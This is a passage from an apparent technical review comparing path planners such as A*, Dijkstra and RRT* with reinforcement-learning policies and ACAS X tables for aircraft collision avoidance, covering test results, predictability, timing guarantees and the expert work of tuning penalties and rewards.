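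The choice of encounters also favoured A*. Stroeve had already found livelock in ACAS Xu (*Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*), and Stroeve and Kroon describe their encounters as problematic for that system. The 24.65% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary traffic. Testing eight geometries, however many times, also cannot show that A* never loses well clear.

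The simulated pilots also followed only the horizontal guidance for staying well clear. They ignored the resolution advisories that ACAS Xu issues as a last resort, so the NMAC figures do not measure how well the complete system prevents collisions. According to Stroeve, ACAS Xu derives the well-clear guidance with a second calculation, which uses the optimised collision avoidance tables to infer when risk increases and is not guaranteed to be optimal. The study therefore tests guidance derived indirectly from optimised tables and provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

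Perfect compliance with instructions may have helped A* as well. Katz and colleagues note that path planners typically produce manoeuvres that require precise control, which pilots may find difficult. In Stroeve's earlier simulations of airliners, differences in pilot response had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

A call to the ACAS Xu table took less computing time than an A* search. A ten-minute A* simulation took 0.053 seconds on average on a Windows PC, and an ACAS Xu simulation took 0.094 seconds, but the A* run usually contained one or two searches while the ACAS Xu run contained 600 to 1,200 calls. Each call therefore took around a tenth of a millisecond, and each search took tens of milliseconds.

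Tests of a second planner support the idea that shared routes matter more than central control. In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues tested *model predictive control* on the same encounters. This method computes the best sequence of turns over a limited period, applies one command, and computes a new sequence a second later. Each aircraft plans for itself, using a Dubins path to predict how the other will reach its next waypoint.

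The method also uses the rest of the sequence to compensate for delay. If a command takes four seconds to reach the controls, the aircraft makes the turn that the plan from four seconds ago scheduled for now. A simpler controller would make that plan's first turn, which was meant for four seconds earlier. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues report better results than ACAS Xu for both fixed and random delays. This is not independent confirmation, because Stroeve is a co-author and the ACAS Xu benchmark is the same. The method assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its true intentions, but no secure standard for doing so exists yet.

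### A learned policy against Dijkstra's algorithm

*Sampling-Based Aircraft Path Planning with Soft Actor-Critic*, by Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, compared reinforcement learning with Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* without a heuristic. The task was to guide an Airbus A320 to a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from 36 points on a circle of radius 277 km, while minimizing a combination of fuel use and noise over populated areas. There was no other traffic.

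The policy received only the aircraft's position and chose the next waypoint, up to 50 km away in each direction. It trained for 200,000 such choices in an air traffic simulator, with the same scoring later used to evaluate its paths. Dijkstra's algorithm used a population map divided into square cells and could step to a neighbouring cell or make a chess knight's move. The simulator then flew and scored the paths from both methods.

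Groot and colleagues tried four network sizes for the learned policy and seven cell sizes for Dijkstra's grid. With equal weight on noise and fuel, the best network scored 40.3 and the best grid, with 8 km cells, scored 39.3, where lower is better. They then compared these two versions at five weightings, and the policy's score was between 2% and 7% higher than Dijkstra's at all five.

Dijkstra's performance depended heavily on the choice of grid. On each of the other six grids, it did worse than all four networks. It scored 43.7 with 10 km cells and 45.2 with 5 km cells, so the good result at 8 km may be partly luck in how the grid lined up with towns. Smaller cells did not help, because noise spreads beyond the cell below the aircraft and the paths had more turns than the grid's weights accounted for. Dijkstra's algorithm found the optimal path on every grid, but that path did not always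 perform well in the simulator.

The policy made about five turns per flight, compared with 9 to 15 for Dijkstra, and was worse at getting round small populated areas. Groot and colleagues suggest that discounting future rewards encouraged it to finish in fewer, longer steps.

They then changed how they used the policy. The usual practice after training is to take the average of the range of actions that soft actor-critic has learned. If the good choices are to pass a town on the left or on the right, the average may lead straight over it. Groot and colleagues instead drew 25 random paths from each starting point and kept the best. They tested this at the two extreme weightings:

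| Method | Cost, mostly fuel | Cost, mostly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, average action | 45.8 | 30.5 |
| Dijkstra, 8 km cells | 44.7 | 30.0 |
| Policy, best of 25 paths | 44.1 | 25.8 |

The improvement was small when fuel dominated the objective, since the best action is then close to the direct route. When noise dominated, the best sampled paths had objective values 14% lower than Dijkstra's.

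Both methods had a reasonable amount of tuning at the start, but the last comparison was less even. The network generated 25 candidate paths and the simulator scored them to choose one, which is a small search. Dijkstra had no similar selection step, such as keeping the best of its seven grids for each starting point. Generating the extra paths also removes the policy's speed advantage. The network took 1.2 milliseconds for one path, against 8.5 for Dijkstra on the 8 km grid, so 25 paths take about 29 milliseconds before the simulator scores any of them.

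### A learned policy against optimal control

*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control Methods for Path Planning* (Le, Yang and Weintraub, 2026) used a much simpler task, in which a vehicle moves at constant speed from one point to another and a circular no-go zone blocks the direct line. The policy used *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs one definite action, here a change of heading. The planner used a *pseudo-spectral* method, which represents the whole path by values at selected points and adjusts them together to minimise travel time.

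The policy's path took 5.5 time units and the planner's took 5.54. This does not show that the policy beat the planner, because the policy only had to get near the destination, while the planner had to reach it exactly. The shortest route round the circle is two straight lines joined by an arc, which takes 5.27 units at this speed. Both paths took about 5% longer than that, though limits on turning or on the starting direction could explain the gap.

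The planner took about 8 seconds to find a path on a laptop. The policy took several minutes to train, but it then produced a path hundreds of times faster than the planner. Its coverage was poor when Le and colleagues tested starting points 20 units apart across a 1,000-by-1,000-unit square. A policy trained from a single start worked only near its usual route. One trained from random starts was more reliable near the destination than far away, and its paths were less direct. Le and colleagues did not run the planner from the same points, so the study does not show whether it would have worked from more of them.

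The tuning was also uneven. Le and colleagues adjusted the reward weights using a map of the resulting rewards, and resumed training after the first successful path proved longer than necessary. They describe no similar effort to make the planner faster. The study used one main start point and one fixed obstacle, so it is best read as a demonstration that a trained network is quick.

### RRT* among moving threats

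A direct comparison with RRT* comes from military route planning. Yücel (2026), in *Advanced Path Planning for Jet Fighter Aircrafts Utilizing Dynamic Threat Level Discrimination*, a master's thesis at Hacettepe University in Turkey, simulated a fighter crossing real terrain between radar and missile sites. There were three scenarios with fixed threats and one in which some threats moved along set patrol routes. Each method flew 30 times per scenario with random wind. These are the numbers of successful flights:

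| Method | Open terrain | Dense threats | Long route | Moving threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dijkstra | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Learned policy | 29 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| RRT* | 23 | 23 | 27 | 5 |

RRT* succeeded in only 5 of 30 flights, or about 17%, when threats moved. Yücel attributes the drop to the difficulty of random sampling in a changing environment. A* and Dijkstra completed every flight in the same scenario, so the result does not show that planners in general fail when threats move.

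RRT* also failed seven times in the easiest scenario, where no obstacles moved. With RRT*, the aircraft strayed from its planned path by about 360 m on average, compared with about 30 m with A*. RRT* seems to have produced paths that a fast jet could not follow closely. Yücel describes the classical planners' output as waypoints that are not necessarily flyable, which a shared controller then had to follow. A version of RRT* that connected its nodes with Dubins paths might have done better.

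The learned policy had trained for 4,000 simulated flights in the four test scenarios, with threats shifted by up to 800 m. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar map. Despite this advantage, it failed in 3 of 30 flights among moving threats, and in 3 of 12 in a smaller test.

The thesis also reports 30 successes out of 30 for a "neuro-adaptive" system that chooses between planning methods. Among moving threats, the system chose a graph search with built-in turning limits. The successes therefore came from a planner selected by hand-written rules.

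Computing times are hard to compare. With moving threats, RRT* took 6.01 seconds and the policy took 3.10 seconds. RRT*'s times in the four scenarios were almost exactly 2, 3, 5 and 6 seconds, which suggests it ran until a fixed time limit. The thesis lists A* and Dijkstra at 0.00 seconds, perhaps because all 30 flights used one stored path.

Other direct comparisons with sampling planners are less relevant to aircraft avoidance. Groot and colleagues cite work on planning brain surgery in which reinforcement learning did better than RRT*, but the anatomy was known and did not move. The tests described earlier for air taxis and medical drones compared tree search only with geometric methods or other planners, so they do not show whether it would beat a learned policy or ACAS X.

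### When open-loop planning loses

In most of these tests, the planner could predict the future well. The NLR intruder followed its shared route whenever it was not taking part in the avoidance, and Schiphol's population and Le's obstacle did not move. Planners do worse when the other aircraft may do several different things. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared open-loop and closed-loop collision avoidance planning for this case in 2011, and showed that allowing for later reactions can improve performance.

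The gain depends on how uncertain the intruder's next move is. In the earlier example of an intruder about to climb or descend, moving at once succeeded 99% of the time if the direction was right and 80% if it was wrong, while waiting and then moving the right way succeeded 97% of the time. The table below adds cases in which the intruder's next move is easier to predict. The open-loop planner moves away from the direction the intruder is more likely to take.

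| Chance of the intruder's more likely move | Open-loop success | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.5% | 97% | Wait |
| 70% | 93.3% | 97% | Wait |
| 90% | 97.1% | 97.1% | Move now |
| 100% | 99% | 99% | Move now |

The two planners make the same choice when confidence in the intruder's next move is above about 89.5%. Shared routes can provide that confidence if aircraft follow them.

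Katz and colleagues likewise conclude from the literature that, in highly uncertain settings, traditional path planning and geometric methods perform poorly compared with closed-loop dynamic programming. TCAS is one such geometric method. After fifteen months of tuning during its development, ACAS X had a 59% lower collision risk and a 59% lower alert rate than TCAS. The two systems differ in more than how they treat future information, so closed-loop planning cannot account for all of the improvement.

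Closed-loop tables grow quickly as variables are added, which helps to explain the A* result. Adding the distance and direction of the ownship's destination to the horizontal table for ACAS Xu, at the same resolution as those of the intruder, would raise the number of states from 472 million to about 755 billion. A planner only needs to add the destination to its cost function. In the NLR encounters, accounting for the destination was an advantage, and no intruder deviated from its plan. A test with intruders that sometimes abandon their shared routes would show how much of A*'s advantage remains.

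### Speed, path quality and traffic density

A fixed policy usually responds faster than a search, but the difference doesn't always matter. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 120 knots, the distance between them shrinks by about 6 m during a 50-millisecond search and by almost 1 km during the 8 seconds that the pseudo-spectral planner needed. An 8-second delay could be acceptable three minutes before a conflict but not in the last half-minute. In the emergency landings near Washington, the planner that Tekaslan and colleagues tested sometimes took several seconds, yet 93.5% of its instructions to other aircraft met the 35-second threshold in the detect-and-avoid standard.

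Neither planners nor learned policies consistently find better paths. Dijkstra's algorithm outperformed the approach policy until Groot and colleagues let the policy choose among several attempts. Among moving threats, the fighter policy's average path was 3% shorter than Dijkstra's, but three of its flights failed, and average path length is a poor guide when one method completes fewer flights.

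There is less evidence on traffic density. Stroeve and Kroon ran A* 400 times with three aircraft, without any loss of well clear. Each aircraft flew an average of 474 m extra, about the same as with two aircraft, but the computing time per run rose from 0.053 to 0.129 seconds. They warn that the computing load could become excessive in dense airspace. In an example with three ACAS Xu aircraft, all stayed far enough apart, but two did not reach their destinations.

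Learned policies may have an advantage in heavier traffic, since each aircraft needs only a quick pass through its network. Groot and colleagues cite their earlier work as showing that reinforcement learning compares well with analytical methods, especially at high densities. Analytical methods calculate an avoiding action directly from the geometry and, unlike path planners, do not search for a path. A fair test would give a planner and a learned policy the same routes and sensor data, then add aircraft until one of them could no longer keep up.

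## Predictability: repeatability, timing and response to small changes

Engineers often prefer planners to learned policies because they regard planners as more predictable. In *Solution Space Path Planning*, for example, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) chose a search method for air traffic control partly because controllers may not trust the "black box" of machine learning. This preference is hard to justify as a general rule. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, and it meets deadlines more easily than most searches do. A difference of a few metres in position can make either a planner or a network switch from a left turn to a right turn, and people can find a good optimiser's output hard to follow.

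### Getting the same answer twice

A* returns the same path for the same input if it always breaks ties the same way. Ties are common, because a detour to the left of an obstacle can be exactly as good as its mirror image to the right. If the program takes whichever tied node comes first in memory, the path may change from run to run. A fixed rule, such as expanding left turns first, prevents this.

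A frozen network also gives the same output for the same input, unless it draws its action at random. PPO and soft actor-critic draw actions at random during training, but in flight the system can take the most probable one. Rounding may still cause differences when engineers move a network to new hardware. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that converts a trained network into aircraft software whose outputs match the original only to within numerical error. Even an error that small could reverse the order of two almost equal actions, as happened when researchers first trained networks to copy the ACAS X tables.

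Ordinary RRT and Monte Carlo tree search depend on random draws. Computers usually generate these with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same draws. With a fixed seed and a fixed number of samples, the planner repeats its output. Fixing the seed doesn't improve the samples, so if they miss a narrow gap between two storms, they will miss it on every run.

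Janson, Ichter and Pavone (2015), in *Deterministic Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, replace the random samples with a regular pattern that covers the space evenly. They measure coverage by the *dispersion* D, the radius of the largest circle that fits between the samples without containing one. Their planner is a *probabilistic roadmap*, which takes all its samples at once, links every pair that is within a distance r and has a clear line between them, and finds the shortest path through the links. Let c be the length of the shortest path that stays at least a distance δ from every obstacle. If r is more than 2D and less than δ, the planner's path is no longer than

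c × (1 + 2D / (r − 2D))

To prove this, we place circles of radius D along the shortest path, with their centres r − 2D apart. Each circle contains a sample. Samples in neighbouring circles are at most r apart, so the planner checks a link between them, and no obstacle is close enough to block it. These links form a chain that follows the path, and each link adds at most 2D to the length.

In a square 10 km across, a grid of 312 by 312 points has a dispersion of 22.7 m. With r set to 499 m, the planner will always return a path at most 10% longer than the shortest one with 500 m of clearance, wherever the obstacles are, as long as such a path exists. If the search fails, either there is no path or every path goes through a gap less than about 45 m wide. A failed RRT search does not rule out a path with wider gaps.

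The guarantee covers planners that take all their samples in one batch, which excludes RRT, and it assumes fixed obstacles and straight-line movement. *Dispertio* (2019) extends deterministic sampling to vehicles with limits on how they move, if an optimal steering method is available. Moving traffic would add time as another dimension and require many more sample points. A roadmap built on a regular grid is close to an ordinary graph search, so it is as repeatable as A*.

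If a planner stops after a set time instead of a set number of samples or nodes, it can return different paths for the same emergency. In the Long Island emergency landings, cutting the limit from 2 seconds to 1 left 27 more aircraft with the simpler Dubins path. A processor half as fast would have about the same effect under the 2-second limit, and other work on the same processor could have a similar effect. Limiting nodes instead of seconds restores repeatability, but engineers then have to show that the computer can always process that many nodes in time.

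### Answering before the deadline

A network does the same calculations whatever the traffic. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a policy trained with PPO that has about 8,320 parameters, so each decision takes several thousand multiplications. Christensen and colleagues timed collision avoidance networks, together with the small tables that correct their errors, on a workstation. Decisions averaged 20 microseconds for horizontal advisories and 46 for vertical ones, and ACAS X needs only one decision a second.

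How long a search takes depends on the situation and on how engineers set it up. Zou and colleagues' planner uses A* to route 2 to 20 aircraft, one at a time, through a simulated sector of Dutch airspace. With grid points 5 nautical miles apart, the fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds on average. A more thorough version usually took over a second with points 2.5 nautical miles apart. With 20 aircraft and the 5-mile spacing, it took over 1.4 seconds when it also had to increase the separation between aircraft. The coarse grid and the fast version save time, but the planner found conflict-free paths for more aircraft on the finer grid.

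For certification, engineers need more than the average running time. They need the *worst-case execution time*, the longest that a program can take on a particular processor for any permitted input. They can calculate an upper limit by examining the possible routes through the program and assuming that the processor is as slow as it can be at each step. A neural network suits this analysis because its loops always run the same number of times.

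Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the running time of each layer of an image-recognition network. The limits added up to 29 billion processor cycles, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles per second. A predictable time can therefore still be far too long. Dividing the work among four processor cores lowered the total by only 8%, because the two slowest layers still ran one after the other. Networks for collision avoidance are much smaller.

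Real hardware complicates the calculation. Cores that share memory delay one another, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues added a margin for this delay instead of analysing it. When they ran the network on a four-core processor, one layer took far longer in one of ten measurements than in the other nine. Their analysis tool did not support that processor, so they could not compare the calculated limits with the measured times. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) adds that ordinary floating-point arithmetic makes timing analysis inaccurate. The paper's network could not be guaranteed to meet a 100-millisecond deadline without a special library.

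Engineers can also calculate a limit for a search by capping the number of nodes, but a cap high enough to guarantee an answer usually allows for far more work than the search needs. For one of the Long Island searches, a limit that covered every possible state would allow for about 230 times the work the search needed.

The practical alternative is for the computer to store a fallback before each search. The fallback is a manoeuvre it has already checked, such as the rest of the previous plan or a standard climbing turn. The aircraft flies the new path if the search finishes in time, and the fallback if it doesn't. The computer must recheck the fallback against the latest traffic, and the worst-case time must include that check. The aircraft then has a manoeuvre to fly by the deadline, but outside observers cannot tell in advance which of the two it will fly.

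### Left or right of a storm

Suppose an aircraft is flying to a point 10 km ahead, and a round storm with a radius of 2 km lies exactly halfway. The shortest way round is 10.8 km on either side. If the storm is 10 m further right, the left-hand path is 16 m shorter, so a shortest-path planner goes left, and if the storm is 10 m further left, the planner goes right. A difference of 20 m in the storm's measured position therefore moves the path by about 4 km.

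A better algorithm cannot remove this jump. Farber (2001) proved in *Topological complexity of motion planning* that a rule giving a path between every two points can vary continuously only if the space is *contractible*, meaning it can shrink continuously to a single point while staying within itself. A flat area with a storm in it is not contractible, because a loop around the storm cannot shrink to a point without crossing the storm. If a continuous rule existed, sliding each destination on the loop back along its path to a fixed starting point would shrink the loop without crossing the storm. The theorem applies to any system that outputs complete paths, including a neural network. Farber's *Instabilities of Robot Motion* also studies how many distinct motions small changes in the input can produce.

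A network that chooses one turn at a time has a similar problem. Its ratings of the possible turns may change smoothly, but the aircraft takes the turn with the highest rating. Suppose that with the storm 1 m left of the route, the network rates a left turn at −20.1 and a right turn at −20.0, and that these ratings swap when the storm is 1 m to the right. Each rating has changed by only 0.1, but the aircraft now turns left instead of right. A network that outputs a turn rate could change smoothly from left to right only by passing through zero, where the aircraft would fly straight into the storm.

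Noise in position measurements can cause a crash near the boundary. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), a deep Q-network had to steer a vehicle around an obstacle using position measurements with small errors. The vehicle got past when it started slightly to one side, but crashed when it started on the centre line. Such errors can make the vehicle appear to be on one side of the boundary and then the other, so that successive commands cancel out. A planner that replans from scratch every second can fail in the same way, but one that keeps to its first path cannot.

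Adding measurement noise can improve a learned policy's performance. *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023) tested learned policies for drones with constant and random measurement errors. With one constant error, a policy succeeded 35% of the time, and adding a little random noise raised this to over 70%. Another policy did badly with very little noise. Engineers therefore need to test a policy across the whole range of expected errors, including the smallest.

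Some jumps come from how engineers encode the inputs. An intruder almost directly behind the ownship can have a bearing of +179.9° or −179.9°. The two positions are only 0.2° apart, but the numbers are at opposite ends of the range. Christensen and colleagues think this is one reason their horizontal networks made more errors than their vertical ones. They suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle, which change smoothly behind the aircraft, but have not yet tested this.

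The usual way to stop a system switching back and forth is to penalise changes of plan. If a new path must be at least 100 m shorter to replace the old one, an aircraft about to go left round the storm will change sides only if the storm turns out to be more than about 60 m left of the route. A policy can use *hysteresis*, changing its action only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary by a set margin, which must be larger than the noise. ACAS X penalises reversals, and the simplified version that Christensen and colleagues used also forbids some changes, such as a climb immediately after a strong descent.

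Designers can also use training to discourage switching. The PPO policy for air traffic control loses reward for excessive or oscillating commands. This should make frequent switching less likely, but the policy still has a boundary between left and right turns.

A high penalty for changing plans is risky when the intruder behaves unexpectedly. At Überlingen, the aircraft needed a reversal that TCAS did not give. A planner should therefore ignore the penalty once its current path is no longer safe. The penalty also makes the system harder for an outside observer to predict, because identical traffic situations can lead to different manoeuvres if the earlier plans differed.

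### What pilots and controllers can foresee

*Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) analyses predictability from the point of view of other users of US airspace. It calls a system *ideally deterministic* if identical inputs always give identical outputs, and *functionally deterministic* if it also behaves the same way whenever an observer cannot tell the inputs apart. A drone that always turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01° is ideally deterministic, but it seems to turn at random to an observer who can judge angles only to within 1°.

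In one simulation of five vehicles, four had to cross a central point. The vehicles used a *potential field*, a method that treats goals as attracting and obstacles as repelling. Across four runs, tiny differences in the starting positions led to completely different manoeuvres. A second guidance system made the vehicles pass each other on the right, and its results stayed the same even with much more noise. Under such a convention, there is still a boundary where a small change switches the manoeuvre, but it is moved away from exact head-on encounters. Guessing is most dangerous in those encounters because two aircraft that each choose a side at random turn into each other's path half the time.

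Neidhoefer and colleagues also flew a drone past a simulated hovering aircraft by five different routes, such as above it or behind it, and the drone took the specified route each time. This shows that engineers can control which way a real aircraft goes. But no pilots or controllers took part, so the flights did not test the claim that people would find such behaviour easier to anticipate.

In Project Bluebird, a British research programme that includes the air traffic control company NATS, instructors graded two automatic controllers by the standards for human trainees (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon is a planner that optimises the paths of all the aircraft. Hawk scored higher for controlling technique because its methods were easier to recognise, while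 Falcon tended to favour efficient paths over "ordered and repeatable behaviours". Searching for the best path therefore did not by itself make the traffic easier for experts to follow.

Each system also received an unsatisfactory grade for safety, although neither let aircraft get too close. Trainees learn to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the two systems did not always do so. Such instructions make traffic easier to anticipate because safety does not depend on a later correction.

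In a later study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the same two systems. The display highlighted the aircraft that mattered to each decision and listed recent instructions. Falcon's display also showed its complete plans. The controllers valued the plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Hawk was generally easier to follow, even though it never plans beyond its next instruction. Hawk still baffled them when it kept giving headings to an aircraft they would have returned to its own route. They also lost trust in a system when it repeatedly failed to act early. These findings are preliminary, and the study did not measure whether controllers could predict the next instruction.

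A display can show constraints instead of a chosen plan. In 2024, the control centre at Maastricht introduced a tool that shows which headings and speeds would cause a conflict and leaves the decision to the controller. Zou and colleagues' planner can draw similar conflict zones to explain why it rejected a route, but they have not tested whether this helps users. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent that lets controllers replay each decision after an exercise. Its designers expect that much detail to be a burden during routine work.

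Neither Bluebird study tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* uses an imagined trial to discuss how a controller might supervise one. It suggests giving the controller contrasting explanations, such as that the policy turned one aircraft left because another was approaching from the right, and would not have done so had the other been 5 nautical miles further away. It also suggests displaying the critic's estimate of future reward as a sign of confidence. A low estimate does not necessarily mean that the policy is about to fail, so researchers would first have to find out how the estimate relates to real safety margins. Reading any explanation also takes attention away from the traffic, and a controller may have only seconds to decide.

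## The expert work each approach needs

A learned policy needs no hand-written avoidance rules, but engineers still have to decide what it should achieve, what it can observe and which encounters it trains on. Much of the work moves from writing rules to designing the training, so a learned policy may not take less expert work than a planner.

### What engineers have to supply

A planner needs:

- A vehicle model, with the aircraft's speed, turn radius and climb or glide limits.
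- A set of manoeuvres, such as the 20° turns in Stroeve and Kroon's A* planner.
- Cost weights for distance, collision risk and anything else that matters, such as people on the ground.
- A heuristic for A*, or a sampling and steering method for RRT.
- A prediction of the intruder's path. The RRT* planner in *Loss of Well Clear (LoWC) Prevention in Multi-Drone Encounters* takes this from broadcast positions or onboard sensors, then checks its own path against the standard definition of well clear.
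- A fallback for when the search runs out of time.

A learned policy needs:

- A simulator, such as the simplified one in which Osipychev and colleagues trained Boeing's policy.
- A mix of training encounters. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, placed the aircraft so that about 40% of encounters would end in an NMAC if the ownship did nothing.
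- A choice of observations. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, gave each drone data on only its four nearest neighbours, because more inputs would lengthen training.
- Limits on the actions. Ribeiro and colleagues found theirs by trial, and settled on turns of up to 15° and speed changes of up to 5 m/s each second.
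- A reward.
- Training settings, such as the size of the network and the learning rate.
- A way to choose between trained networks, since two training runs with the same settings can produce different policies.

The two approaches need some of the same expert work. Both need models of the vehicle and the intruder, which reinforcement learning uses in its simulator, and the reward serves the same purpose as the planner's cost weights. Reinforcement learning needs no heuristic or search during flight, but experts must design the training encounters and choose the observations and the network.

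### How a penalty changes the decision

Suppose an NMAC scores −1,000. Without an advisory, the chance of an NMAC is 2%, and a climb advisory cuts it to 0.5%. The best action depends on the penalty for alerting:

| Alert penalty | Value of no advisory | Value of climbing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −15 | Climb |
| 20 | −20 | −25 | No advisory |

An alert is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of an NMAC by more than the alert penalty divided by the NMAC penalty. With a penalty of 10, that threshold is one percentage point, so the designers in effect accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one NMAC. Multiplying every penalty by ten would leave the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of the two penalties.

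No measurement can supply the right ratio. Someone has to decide how much disruption is acceptable.

The weights in A* pose the same problem. In the earlier example, the planner chose a detour that cost 18.7, including 0.1 for risk, over a straight path that cost 21, including 3 for risk. If the engineers cut the weight on risk to a fifth of its value, the straight path costs 18.6 and the detour 18.62, so the planner chooses the straight path, which passes through the intruder's predicted position. The engineers could instead forbid any path that passes within a set distance of the intruder, but they would have to choose that distance, and the planner would return no path if every path broke the rule.

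An engineer can find a bad weight more easily in a planner than in a learned policy, because a planner produces a new path almost as soon as the weight changes, while a policy has to be trained before the effect appears. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that if a reward gives too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the policy will be consistently wrong in ways that are hard to detect. It recommends recording why the designers chose each weight.

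### Fifteen months of tuning for ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X choose the penalties from which dynamic programming computes its table, rather than writing the avoidance rules themselves. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team produced nine versions in fifteen months. For each version, the team computed the table, simulated it, compared it with TCAS and adjusted the penalties. They measured safety on millions of modelled encounters, and they measured disruption and acceptability to pilots mainly on more than 100,000 recorded TCAS encounters.

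The first version was much safer than TCAS but issued nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

To fix some faults, the team had to add a new kind of penalty. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall, but more of their alerts were disruptive ones that told pilots to climb or descend. The new penalty grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. In the final version, disruptive alerts were 28% less common than with TCAS. Holland and colleagues give both 50% and 59% for the overall reduction in alerts.

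The optimiser could not have found these faults by itself, because it only minimises the penalties it is given. People examined hundreds of encounters by hand to find behaviour that pilots would reject. This was still probably faster than editing rules. The previous revision of TCAS took nearly six years to make only a few changes. However, those six years included validation, whereas the fifteen months ended before ACAS X's first major flight test and the formal work on standards.

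### Searching for penalties and agreeing on priorities

ACAS X has about forty design parameters, according to Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*. Changing them by hand is difficult because their effects are hard to predict, and testing each combination takes a long simulation. *Surrogate modelling* reduces the number of simulations:

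1. Simulate a spread of different settings.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the results of untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Simulate the setting with the greatest expected improvement.
4. Add the result to the model and repeat.

Smith used this method to tune ACAS X for approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where TCAS alerts so often that pilots frequently turn off its resolution advisories. The tuned system was safer than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. But Smith still had to choose which parameters to vary, build suitable encounters and decide how much weight to give safety. Smith repeated the search with five other weightings, which suggests that the right weight was uncertain.

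In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) tried to infer such weights from experts' choices between pairs of designs. Suppose design A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for avoiding needless alerts, while design B scores 0.8 and 0.7. An expert who prefers B must be giving safety less than 75% of the total weight. Further choices narrow the range. Because experts sometimes contradict themselves, Lepird's method treats each choice as evidence about the weights rather than a strict limit.

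In a small test, the starting weights were 99% for avoiding NMACs and 1% for avoiding alerts. With these weights, the search concentrated on safety and produced designs that gave too many needless alerts. After an expert compared several designs, the weights became 51% and 49%. The weights apply to scores measured against targets, so the near-equal split does not mean that an alert is as bad as an NMAC.

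Lepird then used the method in a search that took several months, with eight penalties and twelve performance measures. The FAA, a European research programme, potential manufacturers and pilot associations compared five of the best designs and wanted improvements in three measures. All three improved in the second search, but the new weights may not have been responsible, because that search started from the results of the first. Lepird lacked the resources and staff to run a comparison with the old weights. The thesis does not name the twelve measures because the sponsor's priorities were potentially sensitive.

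### Tuning the reward of a learned policy

Cone and colleagues applied surrogate modelling to a deep Q-network. The network takes 25 inputs and can combine a climb or descent with a turn, a combination that ACAS Xu has to derive from separate tables. They fixed the NMAC penalty at 1 and searched for the best penalties for alerting, reversing and ending an alert.

For each combination, they trained three networks in parallel for six hours. They then tested each network on 50,000 encounters, half of which would end in an NMAC without avoidance. Each test took up to two hours on 1,000 processor cores. They scored each combination by its best network. They tried 147 combinations, which at six hours each would take about 37 days of continuous training.

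Cone and colleagues needed three networks for each set of penalties because randomness in training made the results vary. With one set, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. Such erratic results made unstable settings look promising, and the search kept returning to them, so the team overrode some of its choices by hand. They also changed how they scored the networks, because many had avoided near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by alerting in almost every encounter. The final score gave 80% of the weight to the alert rate and only 5% to NMACs.

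The chosen settings cut the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.0007 per time step and the penalty for ending an alert from 0.05 to 0.013. Ignoring discounting, a 20-step alert then had to reduce the probability of an NMAC by only 2.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, down from 25.

| System | Encounters with an NMAC | With an alert | With a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before tuning | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
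| Network after tuning | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61%, but the network still had about 2.4 times as many as ACAS Xu did. The final test used the same encounters as the tuning, so the network might do worse on new ones. The network also sometimes ordered a turn and a climb together when the designers would have preferred to try one first. Cone and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for this, much as the ACAS X team did for disruptive alerts.

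The study is poor evidence that learning saves expert effort, because its targets for NMACs, alerts and reversals came from ACAS Xu and so relied on work that experts had already done for the table. Without ACAS Xu, the researchers would have had to set the targets themselves.

### When the aircraft or the rules change

The work does not end when a system enters service. A later change affects each approach differently:

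| Change | Planner | Optimised table | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
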